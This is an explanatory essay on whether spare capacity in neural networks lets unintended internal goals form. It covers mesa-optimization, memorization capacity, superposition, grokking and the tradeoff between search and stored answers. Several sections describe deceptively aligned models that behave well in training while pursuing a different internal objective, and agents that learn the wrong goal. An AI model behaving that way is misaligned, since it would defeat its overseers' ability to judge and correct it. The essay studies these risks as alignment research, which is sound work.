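# Spare capacity in neural networks and the formation of internal goals

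## The claim that a full network has no room for goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training process sets from examples. Its capacity is how much it can represent or compute, and its spare capacity is the part it does not need to reach its training performance. Some people who think about AI safety argue that a network with spare capacity might develop goals that nobody gave it, while a network just large enough for its task would have no room for them. If they are right, engineers could make AI systems safer by making them smaller or constraining them in other ways, and the systems might also be easier to train.

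### How a network computes and learns

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which holds a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each one computes its activation from those of the previous layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, data becomes more abstract as it passes through the layers. In a network that handles images, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine to detect faces or objects. These patterns are called features, and the network learns them during training instead of having them programmed by hand.

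What a neuron does with its inputs depends on the network's parameters. Most parameters are weights, one for each connection, which fix how strongly one neuron's activation counts towards the next neuron's total. The rest are biases, constants that raise or lower that total. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give beginners a rule that, for a neuron with two inputs, comes to

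a = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b)

where ReLU is a function that turns any negative number into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose the incoming activations are 0.5 and 0.8, the weights 2 and −1, and the bias 0.3. The total is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and so the neuron's activation is 0.5. A new input would produce a new activation. The parameters stay as they are until training changes them.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the task to fitting a line through data points: choose the parameters that make the loss on a training dataset as small as possible. If the correct output in the example is 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Gradient descent, the standard way of reducing it, works out for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the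 direction that lowers the loss. With η for the size of the step, which *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) calls the learning rate, the update for a weight is

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here the derivatives are −0.5 and −0.8 for the two weights and −1 for the bias. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 2.05 and −0.92 and the bias to 0.4. The output rises to 0.689, and the loss falls to about 0.097. Training a real network repeats this over many examples, adjusting every parameter at once.

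The loss in this example consists only of the error, with no term for the number of neurons or weights in use. An engineer would have to add such a term. A low loss also doesn't show how the network achieved it. As Hanada points out, a network could simply memorise its training data, which is why researchers measure performance on a separate test dataset.

### Four kinds of capacity

Calling one network "larger" than another can mean that it has more neurons in a layer or that it has more layers. Donner and colleagues draw a small network with three input neurons, a "hidden" layer of seven, and three output neurons, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. That makes 42 weights and 10 biases, or 52 parameters. Doubling the hidden layer to 14 neurons brings the count to 101. Adding a second hidden layer of seven instead brings it to 108, almost the same, but an input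 then goes through three rounds of computation instead of two.

The number of parameters is the most familiar kind of capacity, and usually what people mean by a model's size. Feature capacity is the number of patterns a network can represent and keep distinct. A layer of seven neurons can store more than seven features, an arrangement called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another before the network produces an output. It limits any procedure in which each step needs the result of the last. Memory is what a network can carry forward from one moment to the next. A recurrent network, for instance, feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next time step.

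One kind of capacity can make up for another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) observes that a network able to save intermediate results and return to them has much more time to finish a computation, so memory can compensate for a lack of depth. The kinds of capacity can also vary independently. A network may have billions of parameters and pass through them once, or a few thousand that it applies repeatedly. The claim that a network has "no room for goals" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies which kind of room is meant.

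### Where the claim comes from

One version of the claim appears in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, a forum discussion for ideas that posters had not had time to think through. A contributor proposed "sparseness", in which developers would cut a system down during training to the smallest and simplest version that performed acceptably well. They would not accept a system ten times bigger for 0.1% more performance. The contributor argued that such a system would not have the space for deception or for elaborate plans with very distant rewards, because all its weights would serve only to earn it score in training.

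The proposal ends with the qualification that the system would contain nothing that enables deception "so long as the training environment didn't provide any significant reward for deception". This qualification is important because it makes the argument depend on reward rather than space. If training builds only what it rewards, a huge network trained without any reward for deception would lack the machinery for it, just as a small one would. Size makes a difference only if unrewarded machinery tends to accumulate wherever there is room. The contributor assumes that it does and gives no reason, which is perhaps acceptable in a thread for unfinished ideas.

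Another forum comment comes closer to giving a reason. The commenter argues that deception adds overhead, and that training works against this overhead because it amounts to looking for the smallest representation that correctly predicts the output. The commenter tentatively concludes that networks of the present type may never become deceptive. But the loss in the worked example above measured only whether outputs were correct, not how small the representation was. Pressure towards smallness would have to come from a penalty that engineers add or from an inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Such biases are real, but their strength and the sense of "small" they favour are empirical questions.

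### What the 2019 paper claims about capacity

Hubinger and colleagues give the most careful early treatment of the subject, and they partly agree with the sparseness proposal. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters. Their paper examines what happens when gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer; another name is learned optimizer. The objective it uses in its search is its internal objective. No programmer specifies this objective, and it may differ from the training objective, which is the loss or reward that the training process uses to adjust the network.

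"Risks from Learned Optimization" claims that the greater a network's capacity, the broader the set of algorithms that training can find, and the more likely training is to find a learned optimizer, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". The base optimizer is the training process. This condition means that a learned optimizer must do better on the training objective than the alternatives, or better fit the inductive bias of training.

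Without that condition the conclusion does not follow, as Hubinger and colleagues' own example of tic-tac-toe shows. A few simple rules are enough to play the game perfectly. A network a million times larger than those rules require could contain a search procedure, but it would play no better with one, so training to reduce the loss would not favor building it. Chess and Go are different, because the strongest programs of the time searched through possible moves, and a network that learned to do the same might play better. Even then, gradient descent might never produce a search procedure. It moves in small steps that must, on the whole, each improve performance, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it is of any use.

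The condition also creates a more serious problem for the sparseness proposal. On this account, a learned optimizer arises because it helps with the task, so it would occupy capacity that the network is using, and trimming the surplus would not remove it. A full network may therefore still have plenty of room for a goal that helps with the task. Hubinger and colleagues even expect some constraints to make learned optimizers more likely. A hard limit on size, or a rule that keeps connections sparse, favours compressed solutions, and they consider search one way to compress a complicated policy.

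All of this is theoretical. They argued from general considerations because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and because they thought nobody had defined an optimizer precisely enough to check whether a given network contained one. Their statement on capacity is best read as a conditional hypothesis.

### Size and the range of algorithms

The paper also appeared as a series of forum posts, the second of which used the term "algorithmic range" where the paper now uses "model capacity". A reader of that post objected that the two are different, and anyone making a version of the claim has to answer this objection. The reader's counterexample was a tabular learner, which stores a separate answer for each input. Such a learner can have a large capacity but a very narrow range of algorithms.

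A program can play a game perfectly without planning. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or marked X or O, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A table with the right move for every arrangement can play perfectly. A table for chess would be vastly larger but could also play perfectly, and it would only look up moves, without considering alternatives, predicting replies or comparing outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues also write that a tabular model "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

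A co-author replied that the two notions were basically the same, except that "range" emphasized the different kinds of general procedure a model could learn more than its number of layers. The new wording in the paper was meant to avoid confusing machine learning researchers, but I think it also caused some confusion.

The paper's examples fit the reader's distinction better than they fit the word "capacity". Hubinger and colleagues single out recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which have a separate memory they can read and write, as likelier to produce learned optimizers. These designs add memory and the ability to repeat a step, whereas extra parameters alone might only allow a longer lookup table.

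### How to tell whether a network has a goal

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a network has goals. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap runs no search and contains no objective, even though one could describe it as trying to keep water in the bottle. They distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one it is "actively" using inside. In a network, the thing to look for is a goal-like internal state, meaning a variable that represents an outcome and that the network uses to choose outputs that bring that outcome about. A network can have such a state without being a learned optimizer, because it need not search.

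Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, can help show whether a network that steers an agent through mazes to a door has an internal goal.

- **Decoding.** A researcher trains a small separate model to read the door's position from the network's activations. Success is weak evidence. The door is visible in the input, so its position may turn up in the activations whether or not the network uses it.
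- **Alteration.** The researcher overwrites those activations and the agent's path changes. The network does use them, then, but an agent that starts bumping into walls has also changed its path.
- **Retargeting.** The researcher writes in a different position and the agent walks there competently, around whatever stands in the way. The variable now looks like a stand-in for an outcome. A stored list of routes, one for each door, could still produce the same result.
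- **New situations.** Retargeting works in mazes unlike any in training, for which the network cannot have stored a route.

A network that fails at retargeting may still be harmful. In the forum discussion of the 2019 paper, one participant doubted that capable systems would divide neatly into an objective and the abilities that serve it, and pointed out that people do not seem to have a single objective. A system without that division might behave competently in unfamiliar settings but have no single variable for a researcher to overwrite.

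### Having a goal and having the wrong one

Passing all four tests would show that the network has a goal, but not that it has the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with mazes in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. If the agent were then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals would lead it to different places. A separate test dataset would not reveal which goal the agent had learned if the doors in it were also red.

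"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a learned optimizer robustly aligned if its internal objective also agrees with the training objective in new conditions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Deceptive alignment is the special case of pseudo-alignment in which a network behaves well in training because doing so serves a different internal objective. This requires much more of a network than mistakenly seeking red objects instead of doors, since the network must represent both the training objective and its own. A network too small for deception could therefore still learn to seek red objects. Limited capacity also doesn't obviously make this mistake less likely, since red may well be easier to detect than doors.

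### The steps of the claim

The case for small or constrained networks needs four propositions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. **Spare capacity exists.** Trained networks have parameters, features, serial depth or memory beyond what their training performance requires. The answer may differ from one kind to another.
2. **Training fills it with goals.** A goal that makes no difference to the loss gets no direct help from gradient descent, so some other process would have to put it there and keep it there. A goal that does lower the loss belongs to the capacity in use, and removing the surplus would not remove it.
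3. **The goals are wrong.** The network's internal objective must depart from the training objective in some situation that it will meet, as it does for the agent that heads for red.
4. **Constraint prevents this at an acceptable price.** The limit has to stop the unwanted goal while leaving the wanted ability, and it must not push training towards compact search. Developers also have to be willing to accept it. Turning down a tenfold larger network is easy when the gain is 0.1%, the figure in the sparseness proposal, and much harder when the larger network can do things that the smaller one cannot.

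## How training allocates capacity

The claim about goals assumes that trained networks have spare capacity. Researchers have measured how many bits a network can store, how many features fit into a layer, and how much each layer adds to the output. The same network can be short of one kind of capacity and have another to spare.

### Storage in the parameters

Each parameter of a language model typically takes up 16 bits of computer memory, but far fewer of those bits hold information about the training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data to measure how many. Random data contains nothing to work out, whereas a model that answers a sum correctly may have worked out the answer instead of remembering it.

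Their data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, usually words or parts of words. They drew each token at random from a set of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, specifying a token takes 11 bits and specifying a sequence takes 704. A trained model's predictions show how much of this it has stored. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half, one more bit is enough to specify that token, so the model must have stored the other ten. Adding up the stored bits over the whole dataset gives the number of bits memorised.

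Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they memorised levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. One model with 1.06 million parameters levelled off at 3.75 million bits, about 5,300 of the random sequences, or 3.5 bits per parameter. The average across models was also 3.5. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the added precision did not go into storage. These capacity figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

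Models trained on real text stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had not seen. Around the point where the data began to exceed capacity, the loss on new text first rose and then fell rapidly, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store its examples one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads it to general patterns. On this theory, a shortage of storage helps a model generalise, which is a point in favour of smaller networks, but the theory does not address goals.

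Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

The text is about 1,900 times larger than the model's storage capacity. Seven terabytes is only half a byte per token, which looks low, but a higher figure would widen the gap. The model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. This calculation assumes that a ratio measured on models of at most 20 million parameters also holds for one 400 times bigger. Even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of ten, the training data would fill the model's storage.

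A model with this little storage still memorises some passages word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger and when the text occurs more often in the training data. One would expect the effect of repetition from gradient descent, because a passage that occurs a hundred times counts a hundred times in the loss, so storing it reduces the loss more than storing a passage that occurs once.

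The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on how it is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work and uses it to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they know. But *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues showed their models random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" up to 40,000 times, searched extensively for the best training settings, and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts the network could hold.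 Extra layers helped much less.

This result needs careful interpretation because the parameter count that Basareh and colleagues compare with earlier work leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and grows with the dataset. Since a parameter has a fixed number of bits, the pattern can't continue indefinitely unless the table stores much of the information. Still, the experiment shows that a network that looks full after ordinary training may be able to hold more after better training, so its spare storage depends partly on the training procedure and not just on its size.

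### Features that share dimensions

The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which define a point on a plane. Likewise, the activations of a layer with a thousand neurons define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's space. If two directions are at right angles, the next layer can read one feature without picking up any of the other. A plane has room for only two such directions. The direction of any third feature must overlap with at least one of the first two, so when the third feature is active, the next layer also picks up a faint signal for each feature it overlaps with. This interference, which superposition causes, does little harm if the features are rarely active together.

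Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature receives:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

Here W_i is the vector that represents feature i in the layer. The product W_i·W_j measures how much two vectors overlap, and it is zero if they are at right angles. The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

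Take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, spread evenly at 120 degrees. The product of each vector with itself is 1. Its product with either of the others is the cosine of 120 degrees, −1/2, and squaring that gives 1/4. So

C = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

for each feature, and the total is 2, the number of dimensions. The layer could also put two features at right angles and drop the third, for capacities of 1, 1 and 0. That again makes 2, so the plane is full in both cases. If all three vectors pointed the same way, each would have a capacity of 1/3, for a total of 1, and half of the plane would be going to waste.

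The best allocation of capacity depends on the loss. Scherlis and colleagues derive the rule that a feature should gain capacity only as long as giving it a little more lowers the loss by more than giving the same amount to another feature. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would therefore lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if extra capacity would lower the loss by more than this even at that point, and it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss by less.

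They solve this exactly for a simple network whose neurons square their inputs. The solution depends on the importance v of each feature to the output and on the kurtosis of the inputs, which measures how far their variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis is 5, their formula reduces to C_i = 2v_i/λ − 1, with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For three features in two dimensions this gives:

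| Importance of the three features | Capacity each receives |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 0.4 | 1, 1, 0 |

In the last row, representing the third feature would lower the loss, but using the space for the other two lowers it more. If the layer had a third dimension, the third feature would get its own. The worry about large networks is therefore partly right, since a wider layer also represents less important features. But the best network does not represent a feature of zero importance, however wide the layer is, because doing so would only add errors to the output.

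That describes the best possible solution for a one-layer network with independent inputs. Gradient descent might not reach it, and real features are not independent. If the inputs have a kurtosis of 3 or less, features in this model don't share dimensions, and each one gets either a whole dimension or nothing. So we need a further experiment to find out whether language models are in the regime where features share.

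*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network that has to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. Changing a training setting made the network represent either only the most common features or nearly all of them, with overlaps. In the first case, the effect of widening the network depended on how steeply feature frequency fell from the most common feature to the rarest. In the second, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This is because, when many vectors are packed as evenly as possible into m dimensions, the square of the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/m.

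The same study then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand dimensions (the model's width, m). If 50,000 features share 4,000 dimensions, each gets at most 0.08 of a dimension on average. The token vectors overlapped, and their squared overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the exponent of 1 expected from the small network.

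If that is right, language models have no spare feature capacity, because every added dimension reduces interference. But the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, although a model also has to represent more abstract things. They examined the weights that produce the output, not the layers in between. They also note that they did not solve their small network mathematically, and that wider models usually have more layers too, which could explain part of the improvement.

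### Layers that contribute little

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the last step turns this total into a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore skip a layer by leaving out what it would have added. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites work in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its score in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, though the model did get worse at mathematics. Other researchers found that models still work well after neighbouring layers in the middle are swapped. Both results are evidence against a long chain of reasoning in which every layer needs the result of the one before.

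Csordás and colleagues looked for such chains in mathematics, where the chains seemed most likely to occur. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on school word problems and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed what later layers computed much less than skipping one in the first half, and had hardly any effect on the tokens that came afterwards. They also compared easy questions with hard ones, because a model that solves a problem in steps within its layers should use later layers more when there are more steps. They found no sign of this, either in competition mathematics of increasing difficulty or in questions that required combining several facts.

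They also tried to predict the activations of a language model with 14 billion parameters from those of a related model with 1.5 billion parameters and fewer layers. Each layer of the larger model matched best with the layer at the same relative position in the smaller one. So the larger model appeared to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens, which the training loss measures, so the model needs these layers to perform well in training and they are not spare. The researchers suggest that the layers may still be wasteful for a user who only wants the right answer, because that user rarely cares whether the model gives an unlikely word a probability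 of 1% or 2%. The model seems not to use the late layers to perform more steps in sequence.

Even this may not hold for all transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on mathematics problems alone, the models did use more layers for the later steps of a calculation. Across 132 open language models, deeper ones tended to perform better, even after allowing for other differences in scale. The experiments on Llama mostly used ten problems at a time, so they show a general pattern better than they rule out exceptions.

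### How weight decay removes what does not pay

None of these measurements explains what happens to machinery that a network has already built but no longer needs. An important part of the answer is weight decay, which developers use in training most large models. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Each nonzero weight adds to the penalty according to its size, but the penalty doesn't reduce the number of weights in the network.

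Suppose that changing a certain weight w has no effect on the error. Then only the penalty acts on it, and each step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − ηαw = (1 − ηα) × w

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and α = 0.1, the weight loses 0.01% of its size at each step. It halves about every 6,900 steps, and after 100,000 steps less than 1/20,000 of it is left. A weight persists only if it lowers the error enough to balance this loss, or if another computation that does so also uses it.

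The clearest example is grokking. Suppose a network is learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 becomes 37. It soon answers every sum in its training data correctly but fails on sums it hasn't seen. If training continues much longer, its performance on new sums suddenly rises to nearly perfect. This is puzzling because its training error was already close to zero, so there seemed to be little left to learn.

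Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by competition between two circuits, which are parts of the network that compute an answer. One memorises the sums in the training data and the other carries out the addition. Both give the right answers in training, but the adding circuit needs smaller weights to produce an equally confident answer, so Varma and colleagues call it more efficient. It also takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first. As the adding circuit forms, gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit shrink.

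This account predicts that a network will favour memorising when it has fewer than some critical number of examples. Memorising each new sum requires larger weights, whereas a circuit that can add handles new sums with the weights it has. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned to add and training them further on a small part of the same data. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on other sums collapsed, an effect they named "ungrokking". Since the networks stayed the same size, they lost the ability to add because memorising fit the remaining data equally well with smaller weights, not because they lacked room.

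In a simplified mathematical model of the competition between circuits, Varma and colleagues found that weight decay can either eliminate the less efficient circuit or only weaken it, depending on how the outputs grow with the weights. They also acknowledge that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must also favor the more efficient circuit.

One candidate comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how learning systems choose between solutions. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain, an idealised statistical learner with n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

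n × loss + complexity × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a complexity 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its total and the lower complexity subtracts 69, so an ideal learner would choose the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the loss adds 100 and the complexity subtracts 92, so it would choose the more accurate one. This tradeoff arises without an added penalty for complexity. Gradient descent is not an ideal learner, however, and how closely it follows the formula is an open question.

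The strength of weight decay can strongly affect whether a network groks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a network of about 12,000 parameters trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay and in 90% with weight decay of 0.1. At 1.0, no runs grokked and accuracy on new sums was 2%, because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn.

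### What small networks do with room to spare

The networks in grokking experiments are also useful because some of them have far more storage than they need, unlike large language models. If spare storage were enough to make a network memorise, these networks should all memorise first. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using small transformers that learned division in modular arithmetic. For the prime 113, the answers to half of the possible questions contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a storage capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in their networks, much lower than Morris and colleagues' figure, so a network should need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise all of those answers.

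Networks somewhat larger than this learned the general method straight away, without memorising first or showing the delay that defines grokking. The delay appeared consistently only in still larger networks, around the size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Song and Ye timed memorisation separately, on random answers. By the formula they fitted, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data if the answers fill half of the network's storage, but only about 37 if they fill a tenth. Spare storage thus speeds up memorising, and the network learns whichever solution is faster first. The sizes at which the delay began differed systematically from the predicted ones.

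A network's size has less influence on the delay between memorization and generalization than weight decay or the share of the data used for training does. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to 297 runs in which networks grokked. According to this formula, doubling the width shortens the delay by about 17%, doubling the strength of weight decay shortens it by 36%, and doubling the share of the data used for training shortens it by 76%.

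These networks come closest to the situation that the sparseness proposal describes, because they have much more capacity than their task requires. Some had more than 50 times the storage needed for their training answers. The extra capacity made it easier to store a table of answers, which lowers the loss, and there is no sign that it filled up with anything unrelated to the task. Modular arithmetic is a poor place to look for goals, though, because the network has no outcomes to bring about.

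It also isn't obvious what an engineer could trim from a large language model. Removing parameters would reduce its storage, which is already too small for its data. Making the model narrower would increase interference between features, and removing late layers would make its probabilities less accurate. The only surplus seems to be in how many sequential steps the model could run. This is relevant to whether spare capacity leads to internal goals, because searching through options takes steps. But a model with room for a longer search isn't necessarily running one, and weights that have decayed to nearly zero don't contribute to a search. A goal-like internal state needs parameters that compute it and parameters that act on it, and parameters used in this way are no longer spare capacity.

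## When search takes less capacity than stored answers

A procedure for working out answers takes up less of a network's capacity than the stored answers would, if there are enough of them. A tight limit on size could therefore make training more likely to produce a learned optimizer, which is the opposite of the effect expected under the sparseness proposal.

### Storing a path or searching for one

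Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that receives a maze and has to output a path from start to finish. It is trained on only one maze. It could store that maze's path turn by turn or contain a general procedure for solving any maze.

Whether a stored path or a search procedure has the shorter description depends on the maze. A path through 10,000 junctions, with two ways to continue at each, takes 10,000 bits to store. If a search procedure takes 2,000 bits to specify, a training process that favours short descriptions will favour the search. The program will then be able to solve other mazes, although it needed to solve only one to do well in training. With 500 junctions, the stored path would be shorter, and the same training process would favour memorising it.

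The search procedure has to check whether a path reaches the finish, and this check is an internal objective. A program that stores the path has no such objective, but in the long maze it takes more capacity than the search procedure.

The shortest program doesn't always search. A program that follows the left-hand wall gets through many mazes without comparing paths, and it may well be shorter than one that searches. Search is only one way to compress a complicated policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to favor search most strongly where situations differ in detail but share a structure, as in chess, where looking ahead helps in almost any position. A network that has to learn random labels would gain nothing from search, because no procedure can work out a random label.

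### How much search is worth building

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument concerns training effort instead of description length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing a certain level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. The training process could supply them by tuning the network in advance, or the network could supply them itself by searching for a good action when the situation arises.

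Suppose that training supplies P bits and that the network must cope with N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits costs f(x) of the training bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and the N situations have to share them. The search does not have to be shared in this way, since it runs afresh in whichever situation the network is in. Each situation therefore receives

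(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

The paper leaves f unspecified. This example uses P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search takes more capacity than the last. The derivative of the total is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. The last column of the table shows what happens if the network has too little computing power for any search stronger than 10 bits.

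| Situations (N) | Total without search | Best x | Total at best x | Total if x is at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 35 | 32.5 |

With ten situations, training can tune the network well for each one, and search adds only 2.5%. With 40, each situation gets less tuning, and search adds 40%. The amount of search also differs by more than the bit counts suggest. A network that tried options one by one would have to compare 32 options to supply 5 bits, and about a million to supply 20.

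With ten situations, the best x is only 5, so neither a limit of 10 nor a limit of 1,000 makes a difference. A search of strength 20 would lower the total to 80, because building it would use training bits that do more good elsewhere. In this model, training therefore doesn't use spare capacity to build more search than is useful. With 40 situations, the limit does restrict the search, but it only halves the search's strength and lowers performance somewhat. To eliminate the search, an engineer would have to accept the 25 bits that tuning alone provides.

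My choice of f lets search begin with very little capacity, so a little search always helps. That is probably too generous, because much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it is useful. If any search requires an extra 200 bits, the best search with ten situations yields only 82.5, and training does better without it. With 40 situations, search still does better, 30 to 25. The change comes at about 28 situations, so the variety of the task determines whether search appears at all.

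The model depends on several assumptions, some of which Hubinger and colleagues discuss themselves:

- The situations have nothing in common, so tuning for one doesn't help with another. Real situations overlap, which makes tuning more valuable than the formula implies.
- It is possible to count the situations. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, because an environment might always look the same in outline and be random in its details.
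- The cost of building a search does not depend on N. They justify this by saying that search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere.
- Bits from tuning and bits from search simply add up, and training finds the best division between them.
- The supply of training bits is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

Because of the last assumption, P measures training effort, not the network's size. The only capacity in the model is the computing power that limits x, so the model can't predict what would happen if an engineer removed parameters. It also leaves out what the search is for, so a network that searched just as hard for the wrong thing would supply as many bits.

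### Short programs and fast programs

Description length doesn't include running time, and the shortest program for a job can be very slow. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort a list of ten different numbers.

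A penalty on running time has the opposite effect from a penalty on length. In the maze, reading out a stored path takes one step per junction, whereas a search may explore thousands of dead ends first. Hubinger and colleagues regard a learned search as work left for the network to do when it runs. If running time is penalised, it's better to do that work during training and store the results. They therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned optimizers and that penalising time disfavours them.

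A speed prior is a built-in preference for fast computation. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) defines it as a probability distribution that gives low probability to sequences that are hard to compute. The paper's version is too slow to compute for practical use, so an engineer would need a cruder substitute, such as a penalty on the number of layers.

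Fast programs often generalise poorly. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a program that learns to predict spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres mostly hit their neighbours during training, the fastest accurate program checks only for collisions between neighbours, and it fails once the spheres start to mix. The shortest program checks every pair, because a rule without exceptions is easier to state. Hubinger also gives the counterargument that training data with enough mixing would force even a fast program to handle distant spheres.

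Limiting the size of a neural network penalizes both description length and computation. A network without loops uses each weight once per pass, so removing weights shortens the description and reduces the amount of computation. This could either encourage or discourage search. I expect the compression argument to be strongest for networks that apply the same weights repeatedly, because they can have a short description and a long running time. Reducing the number of layers mainly limits how many steps a network can perform in sequence.

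### Whether the smallest circuit can have a motive of its own

The mixture also appears in a theoretical question about Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of simple logic gates such as AND and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer.

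Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, had asked more narrowly whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a program that makes good predictions only because doing so serves some other goal. He worried that such a program might stop predicting well when conditions change. He suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon, because a daemon has to work out that it should predict well. A circuit that skipped this reasoning and just predicted well would be smaller, and it could never conclude that it should stop.

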